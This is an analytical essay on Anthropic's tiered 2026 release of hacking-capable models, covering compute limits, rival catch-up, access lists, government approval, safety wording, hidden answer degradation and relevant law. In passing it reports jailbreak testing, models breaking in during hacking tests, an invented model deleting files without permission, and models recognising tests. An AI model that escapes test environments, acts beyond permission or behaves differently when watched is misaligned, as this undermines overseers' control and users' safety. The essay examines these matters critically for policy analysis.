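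They also correct a popular claim that the OpenBSD flaw cost $20,000 to find. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs, which produced several dozen findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Critics are therefore right that some of the publicity was hype, but wrong about exploits, and Mythos Preview's skill at writing those was a good reason to restrict it. Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity, since a true warning can be good advertising. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially. One would expect him to say so, but it is plausible, because most customers couldn't buy Anthropic's best product for two months.

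### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported in May that some sceptics wondered whether Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview because it couldn't handle the demand. The accusation grew louder as customers complained about unreliable service. Anthropic said it had acted purely for safety. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* said limited computing power may have slowed progress, but safety concerns were shaping the final decision.

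The shortage of computing power was real. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue tripled every quarter, it would grow about 80-fold in a year, but Anthropic was planning for its computing power to grow tenfold.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it expected very high demand, so it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and promised to restore it "when sufficient capacity allows". It changed the plan in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that subscribers on the more expensive plans could use half of their usage allowance on Fable 5, just as Anthropic was cutting the allowance by a third. Subscribers on the cheaper plans got a single $100 credit and then had to pay for each use.

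But these limits applied to Fable 5, the public model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so answering a request should cost Anthropic about the same under either name. A shortage of computing power would be a reason to ration both, not to sell one to everybody and keep the other for a few approved customers, so it can't explain the split in June.

A shortage of computing power could explain more of what happened in April, when there was no public version. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as its successors, which suggests that it was expensive to run, though the high price alone would have discouraged some demand. Around early May, the Trump administration opposed giving Mythos Preview to more than about 50 organisations. Claw Times reported that the administration cited limited computing power as well as security.

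Safety was probably the main reason for the April restriction, and a shortage of computing power may have made the decision easier. Both reasons can be true, and Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had given both instead of insisting on one.

### How quickly do other models catch up?

In early May Amodei guessed that other American developers were one to three months behind Anthropic at hacking and Chinese developers perhaps six to twelve months behind. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which did almost as well as Mythos Preview when the UK government tested both on a complete attack. The release came within a month of Anthropic's announcement.

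Open-weight models matter more in the long run, because nobody can keep a list of approved users for a model that anyone can download. In July, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was about as good at a range of hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the overall gap at four to seven months. It adds that these models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards.

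If the lag of four to seven months holds, counting from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But the institute warned that the trend might not hold for the latest jumps in ability.

An early test supported the warning. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model "significantly below" the newest leading models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none. Even so, Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on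 its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Open-weight models therefore seem to be catching up faster on ordinary hacking than on the hardest kind. This suggests that developers should restrict only the abilities that are still rare. Blocking a model from doing something GLM-5.2 already does would inconvenience honest users and barely slow attackers.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

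Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argued that the gap was even smaller. His company, AISLE, gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, and the models recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the advantage comes from the system that security experts build around a model, which is the kind of product AISLE sells.

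The test became popular with sceptics, including Marcus and the security expert Bruce Schneier. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models had a lot of help. The testers told them which parts of the code to look at, described the kind of flaw to look for and gave hints, all of which made the flaws easier to find.

Pesoli and colleagues make the same point about all tests that use known flaws. Once a tester knows which part of a program is broken, most of the search is over. A fairer test would measure how much time and money a system spends finding that part unaided.

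Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models also relied on known flaws, so this objection to AISLE's test applies equally to Anthropic's comparison.

### What is a head start worth?

Even a short restriction can do lasting good, because a flaw repaired in May stays repaired when attackers get an equally good model in November. Amodei treated this delay as the time available to fix the flaws Mythos Preview had found, which he put at tens of thousands.

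Firefox shows how well this can go. Amodei said in American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* that Anthropic's previous model had found about 30 flaws in the browser, while Mythos Preview found almost 300. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April. It already had automated testing, engineers who could check each repair, and a system for sorting reports.

Many open-source projects have none of these. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made flaws easy to find, so there are now too few people to check reports, write repairs and release them. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox earlier in the year, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were real vulnerabilities, so someone at Mozilla had to read about five reports for each real one. The paper estimates that checking 112 reports costs between $5,600 and $56,000, if each takes an expert between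 half an hour and two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. This excludes the cost of repairs, and volunteers often do this work unpaid.

In an invented example, a restricted model finds 3,000 flaws in a set of programs whose maintainers can repair 200 a month. If rivals catch up after six months, the maintainers have repaired 1,200 flaws and 1,800 remain. A restriction that lasted twice as long would allow 2,400 repairs, and so would doubling the number of maintainers. The developer has little control over how fast its rivals work, but it can pay for more maintainers.

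Repairs can also show attackers what was wrong, because they can compare the old code with the new. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck on 884 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in 2025. Attacks on about 29% of them began on or before the day the flaw appeared in the public catalogue. A hospital that takes two months to install updates therefore benefits much less from the head start than one that installs them overnight.

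Restricting a model is worthwhile while it keeps out attackers who can't get equivalent help elsewhere, but how long that lasts depends on how quickly rival models catch up. Developers could make a stronger case for a restriction by publishing how many of the flaws they found have been repaired, since a long list of unrepaired flaws means that the head start over attackers is being wasted.

### Who was left out?

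The think tank IAPS regards the danger as real, and its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Project Glasswing as giving access to "a few major technology companies". All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and at first others had no regular way to apply. In June Anthropic was still planning a programme that would let security organisations apply "in a more systematic manner".

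Independent researchers waited longer. From April until October a bug hunter who worked alone had no standard route to Mythos.

Organisations outside the United States also depended on decisions in Washington. After the export-control order, Glasswing's foreign members waited longer than the first American members to get Mythos 5 back. A foreign government that had planned to use Mythos 5 to protect its hospitals would have learned that another country could withdraw it overnight.

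Giving large companies access first makes sense for software that many people share, because everyone who installs an update from Microsoft or Apple is safer, including people who will never have access to Mythos. The argument is weaker for a company's private systems. When JPMorganChase searches its own systems for flaws, its customers benefit, but a small bank's customers don't. Criminals who find the large bank harder to rob may turn to the small one, in which case unequal access moves some of the risk to people with weaker defences instead of removing it.

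Pesoli and colleagues warn that a fully closed model can make the benefit to defenders "narrow, non-reproducible, and dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions". They don't recommend giving a hacking model to everyone, because that would also make it easier for attackers to experiment. They prefer verified access for a wide range of defenders, and cite OpenAI's programme as an example because it was expanding to thousands of individuals. Two of the three authors work for Bynario, a company that uses AI in its own work finding flaws.

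Their comparison described the spring, before Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals and OpenAI tightened its own rules for them.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software also complain that a large company with access can look for flaws in a program it depends on and send them hundreds of reports. This makes the company's software safer but leaves the volunteers with the extra work. Pesoli and colleagues propose that whoever finds the flaws should also pay to confirm them and should send a tested repair with each report. They would judge these programmes by how many repairs maintainers accept for each hour they spend.

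When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed up to 25 times as much in usage credits as it gave to open-source security groups. The credits pay mostly for finding flaws, but there is a shortage of people to fix them.

### Results that outsiders can't check

If only a small group can use a model, outsiders can't easily find out how often it raises false alarms, how good its repairs are or which kinds of project it helps. Pesoli and colleagues call this "measurement opacity". They note that the public can't tell whether such a model reduced the total work of keeping software secure, passed that work on to maintainers, or just produced a long private list of flaws.

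This complaint was first about fairness, but it is also relevant to risk. The restriction on Mythos Preview was meant to give defenders a head start, and nobody outside the programme can fully check how well they used that head start.

Some members have published their own accounts. Mozilla and the maintainer of curl gave very different verdicts, which suggests that people are free to report disappointing results. But organisations are generally keener to announce successes than failures, so the curl result might look less unusual if every member had to report.

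The remedy would take little effort. Pesoli and colleagues list figures that anyone searching for flaws should report, including how many reports they sent, how many were real, how serious the flaws were, how many hours people spent checking the reports and how many repairs reached users. Members could publish totals without telling attackers where any particular flaw is. Anthropic could make publishing these totals a condition of membership.

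### The government's list

In May, American Banker quoted Amodei describing the government's involvement as an improvised process that "almost mimics regulation, but lacks consistency". In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies could choose whether to take part, and officials hadn't finished working out the details.

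By the end of that month the government was approving individual customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that about 20 had permission to use GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI hadn't named any of them. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

The White House also has a "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to the most advanced models before the public gets it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

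Early access is worth money because a software company that gets a new model a month before its competitors can fix its products and build new ones sooner. If the competitors don't know how to qualify for it, they can reasonably suspect favouritism, even if there isn't any.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected to the way the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A driving licence office also decides who may do something dangerous, but applicants know what the test involves, and an examiner can't fail them because of the party they support.

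Supporters of government involvement can answer that letting a company decide alone is no fairer. Voters can't remove Anthropic's managers, and officials may know of threats to a power station when Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic partly agrees. On 30 June it asked for a "durable, transparent process", with rules set out in regulation that apply equally to every leading developer.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, blamed Amodei for the government's interest. Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April "and basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks was paraphrasing Amodei, and he added that there was "some truth" to the warning.

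Sacks has a point. A company that warns officials that its product could help attackers cripple important computer networks should expect them to want a say in who gets it. But the warning justifies only some official interest, not any particular list of customers. The theory that Anthropic invented the danger as advertising is also less convincing because the resulting attention led to its two best models coming off the market in June. This doesn't prove Anthropic was sincere, since companies sometimes misjudge their own publicity.

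The argument continued in August, when Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies that have low revenue or spend little on training. These exemptions help small companies that build models, but not a small water company or a lone researcher who wants permission to use one.

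How a government selects customers can also affect risk. If officials choose customers for their importance and how secure they are, the list could be better than one a company draws up alone. If officials choose by nationality or political loyalty, some important defenders won't get access, and some customers who do may not be careful enough to be trusted with the model. Outsiders couldn't tell how officials chose the June list because they didn't know who was on it.

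## How can a developer explain tiered access without weakening its safety claims?

On 9 June Anthropic called Fable 5 "safe for general use". Three weeks later, when the model's suspension ended, Anthropic wrote that strong safeguards made it "safer for general use".

"Safe" means that the risk is acceptable, while "safer" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise be, presumably without the safeguards. Any filter that works at all makes a model safer, even if it remains dangerous. "Safer" is easier to defend, but customers deciding whether to trust the product learn less from it. Axios called the model "safer" on launch day, when Anthropic was still calling it "safe".

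### Five announcements compared

Google faced the same problem in October, when it released its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected cybersecurity defenders. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails.

The table compares that promise with four other statements from 2026. The last column covers only the quoted words, since the companies often said more elsewhere.

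| Statement | Key words | What the developer claimed | What it left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Fable 5, 9 June | "safe for general use" | The public version's risk is acceptable | Which risk, and how much of it remains |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | The safeguards meet OpenAI's own standard | How much of the protection came from limiting customers |
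| Anthropic on Fable 5, 30 June | "safer for general use" | The safeguards reduce the risk | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google on Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | "as soon as possible" | Everyone will get the model after more work on the guardrails | What the guardrails have to achieve first |
| Anthropic on Fable 5.2, 9 November | "allows us to make it available to all users" | The safeguards are good enough for a public release | Good enough by what measure |

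OpenAI gave the fullest reason for going slowly when it admitted that its thresholds couldn't capture every way people might use Sol. This made clear why it was cautious, but not what it hoped to learn from the first customers or what result would have made it stop.

Google avoided the word "safe", so it made no safety claim that the restriction could contradict. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduces the model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Readers had to infer that those abilities were probably also the reason for the restriction.

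*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, 13 days after the limited release. Google had released its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to approved partners on 30 September and to a wider public on 13 October, also 13 days later. The matching intervals may be a coincidence, but they look more like a schedule than a test that each model had to pass. If Google had published the standard for its guardrails in advance, readers could tell which it was.

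The wording for Fable 5.2 is the best of the five. Anthropic attributes the public release to the safeguards, so a reader can see that the safety claim depends on them. On its product page, Anthropic adds that releasing such a capable model "comes with risks", and names large cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The same product page also shows how easily readers can confuse two deployments. It advertises Fable 5.2, but the hacking scores in its comparison table belong to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels the scores correctly, but a customer who skims the table could think that Fable 5.2 comes with those hacking abilities.

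### What an explanation has to include

A developer can fill most of these gaps in about a page. The developer needs to say which deployment it means, which harm it has considered, what it is comparing the risk with, what evidence it has and what risk remains. It also needs to explain why approved users get more access and what would change who qualifies.

The explanation should start with how the model is deployed, because everything else depends on that. According to the September Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1. Others can use Mythos's abilities indirectly through Claude Security, a product open to every customer on the Enterprise plan. A developer that described only the public and vetted versions would leave out this third way the model reaches people.

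Each harm needs a separate claim because the evidence differs. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On misalignment, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low" because of the break-ins during hacking tests. Anthropic could admit that this risk had grown without rewriting its other claims, whereas a company that had only called its model "safe" would have to withdraw the word or pretend that nothing had changed.

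Any comparison the developer makes needs a named model and a date, whether its safety standard is absolute or comparative. "No riskier than existing models" could refer to a rival's best product or to a free model that is a year old.

Evidence for a safety claim should come from the deployment the claim describes. Readers of the Fable 5 launch announcement could easily have assumed that the 1,000-hour bug bounty tested Fable 5, when most of the attacks were on Opus 4.8. The announcement was better in disclosing that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

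Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protections are in place. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This statement is more useful than calling the safeguards robust, because it doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks and a single published technique could prove it wrong.

To explain its choice of users, a developer has to say why it trusts them and why it thinks they need the restricted ability. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which governs early access to Google's hacking models, covers trust fairly well. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Approved organisations may give access only to their own security teams, must track each employee's use and can't resell access. But a careful, ethical company may have no particular use for a hacking model that a badly run hospital urgently needs.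 If the developer explains only why it trusts the users it chose, the hospital can't tell why it was left out or whether a partner could use the model on its behalf.

Developers' explanations are weakest on what would lead them to expand or restrict access. In June Anthropic planned to "steadily expand" access to Mythos 5, without specifying what had to happen first. It was clearer about subscriptions, which would include Fable 5 again once the company had enough computing power. On restrictions, it promised on 30 June to start countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that criminals were already using to devastate a power grid. That promise covers only an emergency, and a hospital that wants access next year also needs to know what would change access under ordinary conditions.

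### A statement for an invented release

Suppose a company has a new model called Larch, which is much better at hacking than its older model, Birch. The company and all its figures are invented. It could announce the release like this:

> We are releasing one model, Larch, in two versions. Anyone with a paid account can use Larch Standard. It blocks requests to write exploits or work with dangerous viruses, and Birch answers them instead. Approved security teams can use Larch Defence, which will write exploits. We believe Larch Standard gives attackers little help that they couldn't already get from Birch. Two outside firms spent 600 hours attacking Larch Standard and got it to complete 3 of 200 hacking tasks, all of which Birch can do. The firms found no method that worked on most of the tasks, but we expect someone eventually will. In 20,000 tasks at our own company, Larch deleted files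 without permission four times, so we recommend keeping backups with either version. Attackers could do serious damage with Larch Defence. We chose teams that protect hospitals, power companies and widely used software, because many people depend on what they repair. To test our checks, we paid people to send us 200 false applications, and we approved six. Someone could also steal an approved account. We will accept more security teams once we approve no more than two in 200 false applications. We will stop blocking any hacking task that free models can already do. If someone finds a method that gets Larch Standard to do most hacking tasks, we will switch off its coding features until we have fixed the problem. We will publish new figures on 1 March.

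That is about 250 words, shorter than most launch announcements. A marketing department might prefer to say, "Larch is our safest model ever and is safe for everyone. Out of an abundance of caution, we are offering Larch Defence to trusted partners first."

The short version has a problem on the first day, and later events make it worse. Larch Defence is also Larch, so if Larch is safe for everyone, there is no reason to be cautious about Larch Defence.

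| What happens | The short version | The long version |
|---|---|---|
| A student gets Larch Standard to write one simple exploit | False | Still true, since the company reported a few successes in testing |
| Larch Defence deletes a hospital's files | False | The warning was right, though the company may have to revise the rate |
| A criminal buys an approved account | The partners no longer look trusted | The company had named this risk |
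| Someone publishes a method that works on most hacking tasks | False | The claim about added risk is no longer true, and the company has to act on its promise |

The long version can still be wrong. If an independent tester gets Larch Standard to complete 60 of the 200 tasks with known methods, the company tested it badly, and everyone can see by how much. The comparison also fails if Birch can't do the same three tasks. Being open to refutation is an advantage, because customers would learn nothing from an irrefutable statement such as "Larch may pose risks in some circumstances".

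The long version also doesn't meaningfully weaken the company's safety claim. It omits a promise the company couldn't have kept, and the restriction on Larch Defence now supports the claim about Larch Standard because both are based on the same account of what the model can do.

### The limits that Fable 5's users couldn't see

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out a safeguard. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier passed their request to Opus 4.8.

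The main text didn't mention that Anthropic had also limited requests for help with developing frontier AI models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the details were in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. For example, if a user asked for help building infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse. The system card described this intervention as "not visible to the user".

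Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing its restriction this way would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

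Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". His complaint is the most damaging because it makes people doubt all the other safeguards too. Anthropic's hacking safeguards protect the public from criminals, but its limits on AI research also slow its competitors. A company that wants people to believe its hacking safeguards are about safety has to be especially open about its limits on research.

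By the next day Anthropic had decided to show users when the limits applied. A spokesperson apologised, told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned of more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the limits, which is the only reason the critics knew about them. But few customers read a 319-page document before asking a question, and nothing on the screen would have prompted them to.

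The small share of traffic affected is also less reassuring than it sounds. Secretly giving a worse answer can do more harm than refusing, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A researcher who asks Fable 5 to code up a new training method could get a deliberately poor version, watch it fail and abandon a good idea. Even if only 0.03% of requests got worse answers, anyone working on AI had reason to wonder about every answer they received.

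### When a safeguard can stay secret

Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits was not foolish, because attackers do learn from visible blocks. The difficulty is deciding what to hide.

A developer can keep secret how a safeguard works without hiding that it exists. A shop puts up a sign saying that it has cameras but doesn't publish a map of their blind spots. An AI company can say that it blocks requests for exploits without revealing the details that honest users don't need: the score that triggers its classifier, the classifier's training examples, and the patterns that lead it to investigate an account.

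Secrecy about a particular suspect is also defensible. When a bank reports a customer for possible money laundering, the law generally forbids it from telling the customer. The bank has evidence about that customer, and the authorities know about the report. An AI company can make the same argument for watching a suspected criminal's account for a few days before banning it, especially if it has told the police.

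Secretly weakening an answer is much harder to justify than visibly blocking it, even to prevent something terrible. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the people who set off a broad classifier are honest. Some of them work in laboratories, where wrong instructions about a dangerous virus could get somebody killed. A visible block withholds the help without that danger. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might waste months on subtly wrong instructions, whereas a refusal would send them elsewhere. But a developer would need strong evidence about the individual before secretly weakening their answers, and somebody outside the company should be able to check that evidence.

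The limits on AI research fell well short of this. They depended on the subject of the request, and the harm they were meant to prevent was indirect. Anthropic could have blocked the same requests openly, as it soon decided to do.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the law that most directly covers such statements. It forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's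 attorney general can sue.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directs Fable 5 through an attack on a hospital, this part of the law may not cover a misleading statement about that risk. It is much more likely to cover a misleading claim about help with biological weapons. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it may not cover every model with dangerous capabilities.

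SB 53 sensibly lets developers remove details from the safety documents it makes them publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years.

President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so SB 53 may not last. Anthropic was still treating the law as in force in September, when it tested Mythos 5.1 against the Frontier Compliance Framework it had written to comply with SB 53.

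US consumer-protection law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. Companies need evidence for factual claims before they make them. Small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, so disclosing a limit only deep in a system card may not be enough.

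A case about weapons scanners shows how the FTC might treat an AI safeguard. In November 2024 the agency accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners could tell weapons from harmless objects. According to the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. When the school made the scanner more sensitive, about half its alarms were false. Evolv settled and agreed to stop making such claims without support. A classifier for hacking requests can also miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones, and a company that advertises a low rate of one error while hiding a high rate of the other takes a similar legal risk.

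Investors have separate protection, which matters more now that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. US securities law forbids false statements about important facts, and also half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that staying completely silent doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule. Its example of a half-truth was a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents he had dessert. The documents for a share sale are subject to stricter rules, under which leaving out a required fact can break the law.

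A developer that never mentions jailbreaks is only staying silent, but one that advertises 1,000 hours of testing without saying which model was tested is closer to telling a half-truth. Anthropic published the missing details in its system card the same day, which would probably help its defence. A court might also treat the word "safe" on its own as an opinion, or as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on. A company may therefore face more legal risk when it publishes specific figures than when it makes a vague promise. Regulators could reduce that problem by asking companies for the figures.

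The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists staged access among the possible protections, including limiting a model to vetted users at first and widening access as evidence from actual use comes in. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code.

Signatories to the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why they consider the risk from a model acceptable, with a margin for error. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is very close to saying what would narrow access. The European Commission could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act's timetable, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However,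 the public may see only a summary of the report, so a European customer can't rely on the Code to learn why a nearby hospital has access and theirs doesn't.

### What outsiders can check

Careful wording is worth more than public relations only where other people can test the claims, because it takes little effort and a company with weak safeguards can hire a good writer.

Outsiders can test the public version fairly easily. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to show that classifiers were passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic put the scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table and explained the gap in a footnote. Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the hacking safeguards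 interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

Anyone with a subscription can check the Fable results in that comparison, but only approved users can check the Mythos results. On a related test of scientific work, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The small gap suggests that most scientists lose little by using Fable for tasks like these, though biologists may lose more.

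Outsiders can also check whether a developer kept its promises. They can see when it widened access, read the rules for applicants, try to bypass the public safeguards, and compare its current wording with earlier versions. Such comparisons show that "safe" became "safer", and that Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment went from "very low" to "low".

Some evidence that looks checkable comes from a different deployment than the one offered to the public. Google had released no technical report when it announced Carbon, according to Franzen. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* lists the hacking scores that Google published, including 54.8% on a test of writing exploits, and notes that Google ran those tests without guardrails. The scores help explain why Google restricted the model, but they can't be used to judge whether the guardrails were ready for the public 13 days later.

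Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, so a critic can accept one and dispute another. For example, it argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and separately that severe misalignment of a kind the company hasn't detected is very unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic realises. Some of the evidence remains hidden, so outsiders can often check the reasoning but not the facts it starts from.

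The public can't check several of the most important facts. Only the developer knows how many harmful requests its classifiers miss, how well it protects the weights, how often its models misbehave inside the company and how many dishonest applicants it approves. Government testers can examine some of this, but the public often hears their conclusions from the company, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards in June.

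For these facts, a developer can hire an auditor, let the auditor choose the tests, and agree beforehand to publish the results. In the invented release, the company paid for the test with 200 false applications itself, so it could have left out the result if it had approved 60 of them instead of six. If an auditor had sent the applications under such an agreement, the public would have learned about the 60 approvals.
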